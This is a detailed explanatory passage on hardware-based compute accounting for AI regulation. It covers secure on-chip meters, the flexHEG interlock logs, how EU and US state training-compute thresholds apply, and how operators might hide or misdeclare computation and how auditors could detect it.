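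The Linux kernel documentation describes meter_certificate, a file that software can read but not write. The processor's hardware supplies the file, which contains usage figures for the On Demand features. These figures may be attested but update only every eight hours, according to *platform/x86/intel/sdsi* (Box, 2024), an Intel engineer's proposed change to the Linux driver. The change would add a second file with the current values, which Box describes as "untested", apparently meaning unattested.

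An earlier piece of code by Box shows the certificate's contents. They include the processor's identity number, a counter for each feature and the unit of measurement, which is in milliseconds. The counters therefore appear to record how long each feature was in use. (The certificate also has a field named "signature", but this is a four-character label and not a cryptographic signature.)

The commercial arrangement resembles an adversarial audit, because the customer had the processor and would gain from a low reading, while Intel wanted the true one. However, a count of milliseconds does not measure how much work a feature did in that time. The eight-hour delay would also be awkward for AI chips. In eight hours, 100,000 H100s at full speed could perform 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than a quarter of the EU figure. The next certificate would include that work, but the auditor could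 not match a reading to an exact moment.

Intel seems to have ended the On Demand programme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived its public code repository in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that On Demand existed on the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon processors but is missing from Xeon 6, and suggests that Intel probably dropped it because it was unpopular. The example shows that a chipmaker can ship a usage meter for a commercial reason and remove it when that reason disappears.

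### Secure meters

O'Gara and colleagues propose a secure meter that would count much the same things as a performance counter but would be outside the user's control. It would cover arithmetic operations, total instructions, tensor-core use, transfers to and from memory, and transfers off the chip. Off-chip transfers matter because large training runs need chips to exchange data quickly. If an agreement limited how fast a user's chips could communicate, a regulator could use the meter to check that the user stayed within the limit.

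A secure meter might still allow resets under specified conditions, such as the renewal of a licence. Suppose a licence allows 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about 12 days of an H100's work at full speed, and each renewal resets the meter to zero. An auditor who reads 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> on the meter knows how much of the current licence the operator has used, but not how much work the chip did before the last renewal. Each renewal would have to leave a signed record of the meter's value just before the reset.

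The auditor must also be sure that no renewal is missing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest numbering the licences and comparing each number with a non-resettable counter on the chip, which would reveal a licence used twice or out of order. It would be simpler to keep two totals, as New York's voting machines do. The licence system could reset one, while the other would keep rising for the life of the chip.

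O'Gara and colleagues consider signing the meter's readings with either a trusted execution environment on the AI chip or a separate processor next to it. A separate processor would not slow the main chip's work. They leave open how much access to the chip it would need. Access to the counters might be enough to account for operations, but recognising the type of work might require access to the GPU's memory, which would expose more secrets and give attackers more targets.

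Ansari groups the published designs for on-chip metering into three architectures. One spreads small meters across the chip, another puts a single monitor inside a sealed enclosure, and a third adapts the performance counters that chips already have.

### Thousands of blocks with a falling allowance

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or deciding where to send a packet of data, and stores a usage allowance that falls by one each time that function runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip starts producing faulty results.

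To get more allowance, the block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce, so the owner cannot use the licence twice. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits and then raises its allowance.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the block does not need memory that survives a power cut. This also discourages the operator from cutting the power to reset the block, since doing so erases any remaining allowance. If the blocks are intact, an authoriser can therefore be confident that the chip has done no more work than its licences allowed.

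That upper limit may be well above the true figure. Suppose each licence covers 12 hours of work and the chip restarts one hour after receiving one. The restart erases the remaining 11 hours, so the operator requests another licence. The authoriser has approved 24 hours of work, although the chip can have done at most 13. An operator could not hide extra work this way, but the total would not give an auditor an exact count.

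The blocks also don't report their readings. In Petrie's main design, they hold no secret key, so an attacker has no key to steal, but a block also cannot sign anything. An auditor trying to identify which chip had requested a licence would need a separate signing component. One variant leaves a permanent record because it burns one bit of memory per licence to keep the nonces unique. About 2,000 bits would cover daily licences for five years, and an inspector could in principle read those bits as a count of licences.

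Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. With so many blocks, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control. Common tools for editing circuits are also too coarse for the features of modern AI chips.

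Ansari objects that the blocks are spread over the whole chip, with no single protective boundary around them. Petrie suggests a secure enclosure as an additional defence. The chip's designers would also have to check that every path through the chip passes through several blocks, because otherwise an attacker could rewrite a program to use only the unprotected paths. No one has built the design yet. It uses standard circuit components, but it would have to go into a new generation of chips because the blocks can't be added to finished ones.

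### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexHEG design relies on a more capable monitor, the processor inside the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor. It would sign a certificate that the accelerator's work followed agreed rules, so the auditor would not have to see the work. CNAS (2024), a report from an American think tank, sketches a related idea in which every high-performance AI chip for data centres would have a hardened security module.

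The data available to the guarantee processor depends on where it is connected. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through a component called an interlock. The interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, so the guarantee processor does not have to rely on the chip's own reports. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. This reveals which chips are working together.

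The closer the interlock is to the chip's arithmetic units, the more traffic it has to handle. The table shows Petrie and Aarne's figures for an H100. The last column is their rough estimate of the encryption work as a share of the chip's computing power, though dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently.

| Connection | Data per second | Encryption work |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | about 3,000 GB | 11% |
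| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Ansari considers it an open question how much passing all the chip's traffic through a monitor would reduce performance. These estimates are only a partial answer, because they cover encryption but not analysis of the data.

An interlock would also miss arithmetic done entirely inside the accelerator. The guarantee processor could get some of this information from the accelerator's performance counters or the instructions sent to it, but only if the accelerator reported its counts and executed its instructions correctly. It could also read the accelerator's memory and repeat a sample of the calculations, without revealing in advance which results it would check. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units they count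 on a Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the total.

Petrie and Aarne hope to keep the added cost to roughly 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, and suggest that 5 percent might be acceptable if regulation required it. A guarantee processor built into the accelerator would be the most secure, but only the chip's manufacturer could add it. Other companies could retrofit one by replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between groups of accelerators and can often encrypt it. However, the data that nearby GPUs exchange over NVLink does not pass through the network card.

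A guarantee processor would help an auditor mainly because it could be small and open to inspection, even if the accelerator's design remained a trade secret. However, an attacker who defeated it would defeat the whole meter. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result that at least two of them produce. A flexHEG prototype exists, but it measures the accelerator's power use from outside and has no access to its data.

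### Hardening the existing counters

The cheapest design keeps the performance counters but removes the operator's control over them. According to Ansari, the RAND report also proposes adding circuits that compare the counts with maximum values set by a licence. Such a meter would need little new circuitry and could measure everything that today's counters measure, from operations to memory traffic. It would also have the same limits, including the inability to show what a calculation was for.

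Ansari rates this approach as the weakest against a determined adversary because software can reach today's counters through firmware interfaces designed for debugging. This criticism applies mainly to how the counters are read. Their location on the main chip is an advantage because, according to Petrie and Aarne, signals are much harder to alter if they never leave it. A manufacturer could fix much of the weakness Ansari describes by removing the reset command, keeping lifetime totals and signing them on the chip. It would also have to add protected storage and separate totals for each number format.

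Some of this might be possible on chips already in use. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors that manage the chip, and Petrie and Aarne suggest reprogramming them to monitor its work. Only Nvidia could do this, because the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. An attacker with physical access might still get around this check by disturbing the voltage while the chip verifies the signature.

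Ansari recommends adapted counters for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud providers are cooperative, and guarantee processors in enclosures for international agreements. That seems sensible, but even a cooperative provider's figures would be hard to check if the provider could reset the counters. Signed, non-resettable totals would be useful for both domestic regulation and international agreements.

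### How long a meter would take

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and that sufficiently widespread deployment would take another 4 years. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range using a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, the time that figures from the research group Epoch AI suggest it takes for an older generation of chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development after a new one appears. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. It would be longer if companies bought new chips more slowly, because the old ones would remain competitive.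 Retrofitted hardware could arrive sooner, and Petrie and Aarne aimed to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, however, Ansari still placed it in the research stage.

Both estimates assume that a manufacturer has decided to build the meter, but no leading chipmaker appears to have announced one. Throughout the changeover, operators would have both metered and unmetered chips. An auditor would need to know how many unmetered chips an operator still had, because an undeclared job on those chips would not change any meter reading.

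## What an operation count says about training and inference

Legal limits on computing apply to models, but a secure meter would count the operations of one chip. Training a leading model takes many accelerators, and an operator may use the same accelerators to serve customers at other times. Even if every chip had a meter, adding up the readings would give the total for a data centre, not for any particular model trained there.

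Petrie and Aarne describe two ways an operator could exploit this even though the meter readings are correct. It could claim that 80 percent of its computing is inference and 20 percent is training, when the whole data centre is working on one large training run. It could also admit to training but present a single large run as several unrelated ones, carried out one after another.

### A log that travels with the data

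Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count all the operations that could have contributed to a piece of data, such as a finished model. It relies on the interlock, the component of their flexHEG design that all data entering or leaving an accelerator must pass through. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate operation count for every source. A source is usually one accelerator during one session, which lasts from power-on to power-off. The log works in four steps:

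1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again, which erases any data in its memory.
2. The interlock creates an identity number for the new session and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are missing from its own log. If a source is already there, the interlock keeps the higher of the two counts.

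Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. Together they have performed 3,000 operations. If each kept a single total and added any total that arrived with new data, B would reach 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Sending the data to B and back once more would bring A's total to 13,000, even if neither accelerator performed any more operations.

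With separate counts, B's log lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. When the result comes back, A already has its own 2,000 and adds only the line for B, so the log correctly totals 3,000. Further exchanges don't change that total. Keeping the higher of two counts for the same source is safe because a source's count never falls during a session, so the higher count is always the later one.

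Each line of the log needs 16 bytes for the session's identity and 12 for its count, so a log with a million sources takes up about 30 MB. An H100's NVLink connections carry 450 GB a second in each direction, so sending the log would take about 67 microseconds. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. The overhead would matter more for short, frequent messages, but some machines in the network could summarise the counts for whole groups of accelerators.

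An accelerator may start sending a result before the computation is finished, when the log has already been sent. To cover the remaining operations, the interlock would add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeded that allowance. These allowances do not build up, because the receiver keeps the highest count and doesn't add successive counts together.

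An auditor could compare a chip's session counts with its separate, non-resettable lifetime total. The counts from all of the chip's sessions should add up to the rise in that total. The log also depends on an accurate local count from each accelerator.

In most cases the log gives an upper limit on the work used to produce the data an accelerator sends, because it counts everything the accelerator did in that session before sending the data, including any unrelated work. However, it can miss work whose results never leave the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a failed attempt to generate reasoning for another model to learn from.

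A signed certificate with the log accompanies a finished model when it leaves the system. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest that the devices could combine their records into a claim that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without disclosing the exact number to the auditor. The devices might even confirm that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on them.

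### Earlier work hidden in outside data

An operator could save a half-trained model on an ordinary disk, restart the accelerators and load the model again as if it were new data. The log would then start at zero and omit the months of training already done. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". The interlock cannot reject everything that arrives without a log, because a training run always needs some data from outside.

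One solution is for the interlock to record the amount of outside data and a hash of it. The operator would later have to show that an auditor had inspected data with the same hash and found that people had produced it. The auditor could check a random sample and trace where it came from. This would be difficult for text from the internet, because AI now writes much of it.

The other solution is to delay outside data. An auditor or a public blockchain could show that a hash of the data existed months earlier. Suppose the accelerators stop any job at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and accept only data that is at least three months old. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an operator would need 10 restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> by reloading the same model. A delay of even a few seconds might prevent an operator from secretly joining two groups of accelerators that are training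 at the same time. The groups would have to exchange results constantly, so the delay could slow them considerably.

Small amounts of unexplained data could enter immediately, as long as the interlock kept a running total. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 GB at two bytes per weight, so a 1 GB allowance would be far too small to let it in. But 1 GB could hold a lot of text written by another model, and training on such text can pass on some of that model's abilities.

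### Matching the total with declared jobs

An auditor may instead want to know what a whole set of chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting as verifying how much computing an operator has done and checking that declared uses account for a large share of it. The remaining operations are the unexplained count, as in the clinic camera example but on a much larger scale. If there are too few of them for a large job, the operator cannot have run one secretly on those chips, but finding hidden data centres requires a separate search.

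The auditor also needs to check the declarations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that operators keep a register of their chips' activities. The auditor would then rerun parts of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Rerunning the jobs requires access to the operator's code, which some governments might guard as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons.

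Without an operation count, the auditor could still count chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were active. But Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation, the share of its peak rate that it achieves, can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. The number of operations in a chip-hour could therefore vary 90-fold, an uncertainty that a secure meter would remove.

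### Operations that the model did not need

Even an exact meter reading will usually be higher than a developer's own figure because of padding and recomputation. Recomputation can add much more than padding.

Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the model processes some data and produces an output. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust each weight, using activations, which are intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all the activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when the backward pass needs them.

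The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. If the forward pass takes one unit of work, a full training step takes three. Recomputing every activation adds roughly one more forward pass, for a total of four. The meters would therefore record 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a run that needs 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> without recomputation.

Engineers distinguish these numbers with two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) includes only the operations the model needs, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) also includes the repeated ones. In this example, a chip running at 40 percent HFU would have an MFU of 30 percent. The two are normally equal for inference, because it has no backward pass.

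To compare a developer's declaration with the meter readings, the auditor multiplies the declared operations by the ratio of HFU to MFU, here 4/3. An operator could cheat by overstating the ratio. If a run needed 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and recomputed nothing, the operator might claim that a quarter of them were repeats and declare only 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

An auditor could test the claim by rerunning a small part of the job and counting its operations. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could set a maximum ratio. A maximum of 1 would ban recomputation and simplify the accounting, but would make training much less efficient. A maximum of 4/3 would allow one full recomputation of the activations and still restrict how much an operator could hide.

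### Number formats and sparse models

Developers increasingly train models with less precise numbers, such as 8-bit ones, because chips process them faster. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the thresholds in EU law, tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore does not lower a training run's operation count, although it shortens the run.

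Format matters more to an auditor who estimates the total from chip-hours and a peak rate, because assuming the wrong format could make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. American state laws also count integer operations (calculations with whole numbers), so a meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss part of the total. An operator could also keep the meter's reading low by doing some of the arithmetic with integers.

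An auditor also has to know whether a meter counts operations that the chip skips because a model is sparse. A model is sparse if many of its calculations involve zeros or if it uses only some of its weights at a time. Nvidia's tensor cores can skip half of the multiplications when two of every four weights are zero. Nvidia then advertises twice the chip's usual peak rate, as if it had performed the skipped operations too. In a worked example for the H100, the European Commission uses the lower rate, 989 trillion operations a second.

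Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only a few parts of the model. For an ordinary dense model, which uses all its weights every time, the Commission gives the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 stands for two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

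Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has a trillion weights but uses only 50 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations using all the weights and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> using only the active ones. The first number is above the American thresholds, and the second is below even the European one. The second is correct, but an auditor relying on the formula would have to confirm how many weights the model uses for each token. A meter would make that check unnecessary because it counts the operations the chips performed.

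### Ninety days on 10,000 chips

Suppose an operator has 10,000 accelerators, each with a secure meter and a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. An auditor reads the meters twice, 90 days apart.

1. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips could have performed at most 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7,776,000, or about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
2. The meters rose by 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is 40 percent of the maximum.
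3. The operator declares that 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> of these operations were inference.
4. The remainder is 0.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

The remainder is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so if the declaration is true, the operator cannot have exceeded that threshold in training on these chips in that time. But if the declaration is false, all 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could have been used to train one model. To rule out a training run above 10<sup>25</sup>, the auditor has to verify that at least 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations were inference, which is 87.5 percent of the inference the operator declared. The meters don't help with this because they count multiplications the same way for training and inference.

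Meters help the auditor account for idle and inefficient time. Without them, the auditor would know only that the operator had 21.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming that declared jobs ran efficiently, because otherwise an operator could get more work out of the chips than the auditor allowed for. At 50 percent utilisation, the declared inference would account for 13.3 million chip-hours. The other 8.3 million could have supported another 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, enough to cross the EU's threshold even if the whole declaration was true.

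An operator hiding a training run would want to exaggerate its inference. Baker and colleagues describe several methods, along with possible defences:

- The operator could declare the same job more often than it ran. The auditor could look for duplicates and require the operator to store and reuse answers instead of computing them again.
- The declared program could contain calculations that the operator never performs. The auditor could inspect the code for unnecessary work, but Baker and colleagues think that this is the hardest trick to counter.
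- The operator could find a cheaper way to predict the model's answers without running the whole model. The auditor could ask for intermediate results as well as answers.

The auditor can also convert the declared total into tokens. If the operator's model uses 50 billion weights for each token, inference takes about 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. The declared total would then correspond to 240 trillion tokens, or about 2.7 trillion a day. An operator serving that many tokens to paying customers should have billing records for them. Measurements from outside the chips may also help distinguish inference from training.

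### What counts under EU law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption with evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones.

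The total accumulates from the main training run through later development by the same company. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should include all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Work | Must the developer include it? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
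| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Evaluating the model or testing it for weaknesses | No |
| Research that helps only through lessons people learn from it | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs help to train this one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

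A meter would count all the work in the table that ran on the metered chips, so its total could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> even if the legal total did not. The operator would need records to justify each exclusion, and the auditor would need to check them.

The rule on synthetic data makes the 90-day case harder. Synthetic data is material that an AI model generates, often to train another model. Generating it is inference, so an operator could truthfully declare it as inference. But if the data stays private and is used in training, the operations that generated it count towards the new model's total. If the operator in the example used all 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> leftover operations to train one model, another 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for private synthetic data would bring that model to the threshold. Those 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations are an eighth of the declared inference. The auditor therefore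 has to establish both that the work was inference and what the operator did with the outputs.

If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. A flexHEG log might miss the work of generating the 90 rejected samples if the accelerators that did it never sent anything on.

Developers may estimate the total by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. One method is the formula for dense models. Another multiplies the number of chips by the duration, the peak rate and the average utilisation. For the 90-day case, this second method gives 10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4, or 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which matches the meter readings. A meter would replace the estimated utilisation with a measurement, but the developer would still have to decide which operations to include.

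The 30 percent margin is wide for an auditor. A developer who honestly reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations may have used up to 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission allows the margin partly because developers must estimate the count before the main training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. An auditor could use a meter to check whether the estimate was reasonable, but only afterwards.

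The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They still matter because the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### American state thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than that number of integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating the attempts is also a form of inference, so the label "inference" causes the same difficulty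 as in Europe.

New York's law originally applied only if the computing had also cost more than $100 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version follows California on which models it covers. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* quotes the same limit of 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations and notes that Illinois is the first state to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits.

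The 90-day case is much easier to audit under the higher threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The meters rose by 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the chips could not have reached the threshold even if every operation was training. The auditor would not have to verify that any of the operations were inference, as long as the operator had no other chips and the model had no earlier training. Peak capacity alone could not rule out crossing the threshold, because these chips could have performed up to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 8-bit arithmetic.

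Only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced.

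California requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The reviewers must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. An operation count from a secure meter would be one way to verify this, but for now the totals still come from developers.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A company can download a finished model and fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller amount of data. This can change what the model does with a tiny fraction of the original computation. Suppose the original developer used 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the second company adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total of 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> is above California's threshold, but the second company's meters would record only about 2 percent of it, so its auditor would also need the first developer's figure.

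The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify another developer's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that when the company cannot know or estimate the computing used for the original, the cutoff for the computing used in the modification is a third of the relevant threshold. For a model already in the highest-risk class, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A company below the cutoff does not take on the developer's duties, even if its changes make the model more dangerous.

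A flexHEG log could track a model from one company to the next, as long as both companies used interlocks and the certificate stayed with the weights. If the weights arrived without a certificate, the log would list them as outside data of unknown origin.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a model, called the student, on the outputs of a more capable parent model. The student can acquire many of the parent's abilities with far fewer operations. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and the student takes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, including those used to generate the parent's outputs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer does not have to count the parent's training, so the student's total is well below the EU threshold.

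A flexHEG log would include both and report 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, because the parent's training contributed to the student's training data. Both numbers are correct, but the smaller one measures the computation used to make the student, while the larger one measures all the computation its abilities depend on. A log with separate counts for each source could provide both numbers if the auditor knew which sessions belonged to the parent.

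Lawmakers have tried to close this gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists knowledge distillation as a separate criterion in the original New York law. Enforcing such a rule would require evidence of where a student model's training data came from. If a company collected the parent model's answers through an ordinary paid account, the company's own meters would show only the student's training.

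### One training run at several sites

An operator could divide a training run among sites that each look too small to matter. In 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, a site with 1,000 of the accelerators in the example would perform 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Four such sites would together exceed the EU's threshold, and 33 would exceed California's. An operator could also rent chips from several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part of the run.

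Training across distant sites used to be impractical because accelerators had to exchange so much data, but newer methods need less communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, and that an agreement between rival states may have to cover even fairly small data centres. Covering them would make compute accounting more expensive, since every additional site needs meters, inspections and checks on its declared jobs.

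An auditor who knows all the sites can add up their readings to get the right total, but the total doesn't show whether the sites worked on the same model. A flexHEG log would show this, because each transfer between sites would include the counts from the chips that had contributed. If an operator sent the data without the log, the receiving interlock would record the data as unexplained.

### Computing at the time of use

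Developers can now get better results by using more computing during inference as well as training. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers can also let a model make many attempts and then choose the best one. This computing does not add to the model's training total unless the outputs are used for training.

A model that performs 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token uses 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations to write a 500-token answer. If it instead makes 100 attempts at the same question, each with 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, or 10,000 times as many. The extra computation doesn't change the model's legal classification, but it may let the model solve problems that it could not solve before.

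Scher and Thiergart focus on limits for the main training run because such limits are easier to define and verify. They expect substantial dangers from later training and inference as well, and expect better algorithms to allow dangerous models to be trained with fewer operations. International agreements may therefore eventually have to limit how much inference an operator performs, or for what purpose.

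A limit on total operations would suit a usage counter well, because the auditor could apply it to the whole reading without separating training from inference. In the 90-day case, the operator would have exceeded a cap of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on all uses, whatever it declared. However, such a cap would restrict harmless customer service as much as dangerous research. A rule about purpose would avoid this problem, but the auditor would then have to find out what the 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> inference operations were for.

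## Checking the count from outside the chip

A secure counter doesn't show what the chip's operations were for, and it could miss some of them without any trace in its signed readings. A second, independent measurement can help with both problems.

Electricity is the obvious thing to measure, because a chip can't compute without it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. If the counters there barely rise over a weekend while the supply stays near 10 megawatts, the auditor has good reason to think the counters failed to record some of the computation. The auditor can put their own sensor on a cable outside the chip, where the operator's software can't change its readings.

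### Estimating operations from electricity

In 2026, a researcher tried to estimate the number of operations in a training job on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for experiments. The method takes the energy the board used above its idle level, subtracts the energy spent on moving data and running other parts, and divides the rest by the energy one operation uses.

The test used 21 small training jobs with known operation counts. For each of 200 random divisions of the jobs, the researcher set the method's constants with 14 jobs and estimated the operation counts of the other seven. The estimates were off by 4.5 percent on average, but 59 percent of the divisions included at least one job with an error above 10 percent. In the 90-day example, a 4.5 percent error would be 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a seventh of the EU threshold.

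That would be a useful check on a counter, but the conditions were easy. Nobody tried to disguise a job, every job used the same 32-bit number format, and the readings came from the board's own sensors.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how well power draw can be used to check a chip's operation count when the operator wants to mislead the auditor. In their threat model, the operator controls everything about the chip except the power meter. Operations don't all take the same energy, so the same electricity reading can fit very different operation counts. On an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, they measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the figure ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules depending on the data.

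The auditor has to accept any reading that an honest operator might have produced. Kimpson and colleagues use this to calculate how much hidden work a power meter can't rule out. The answer is the smaller of two limits, both given as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format:

energy limit = (*h* × (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) + *e*) / *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

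time limit = (1 − *h*) × *g*

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>min</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation might take, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least a hidden one might take. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds *e*, and *g* is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to that of the declared work.

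Suppose the declared work is 16-bit and uses 40 percent of the chip, as in the 90-day example. With the A100 measurements, the energy limit is (0.4 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 1.11. The time limit is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, because 8-bit work runs twice as fast. The lower limit applies, so the auditor can't rule out hidden work of up to about 1.11 times the most the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic. This limit peaks at 1.16, when declared use is 42 percent.

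This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without the total energy looking suspicious, so the true limit lies between 0.41 and 1.16. They then calculated how far extra knowledge would lower it. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions in the rows above.

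| What the auditor also knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That hidden operations cost as much as those in two measured language-model layers | 0.071 |
| That the chip was in use throughout, so its idle power was not at its lowest | 0.059 |

The second row also requires the auditor to know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet reliably observe from outside. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. The third row replaces the operations that used the least energy in the experiment, useless multiplications by zero, with real ones that used about five times as much. The assumption that a cheat wants useful results is reasonable, but two layers are a small sample of useful work.

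Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the formula to many chips. If the single-chip figures applied to the 90-day example, a limit of 0.41 would allow 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> hidden operations, more than the meters recorded in total. A limit of 0.059 would allow 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the EU threshold. Electricity alone is a weak check on a busy chip's counter, but it works better on chips that the operator says are not in use. By the same formula, the limit for an idle A100 is about a quarter of its capacity, and a chip supposedly in storage should draw no power.

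### Recognising training

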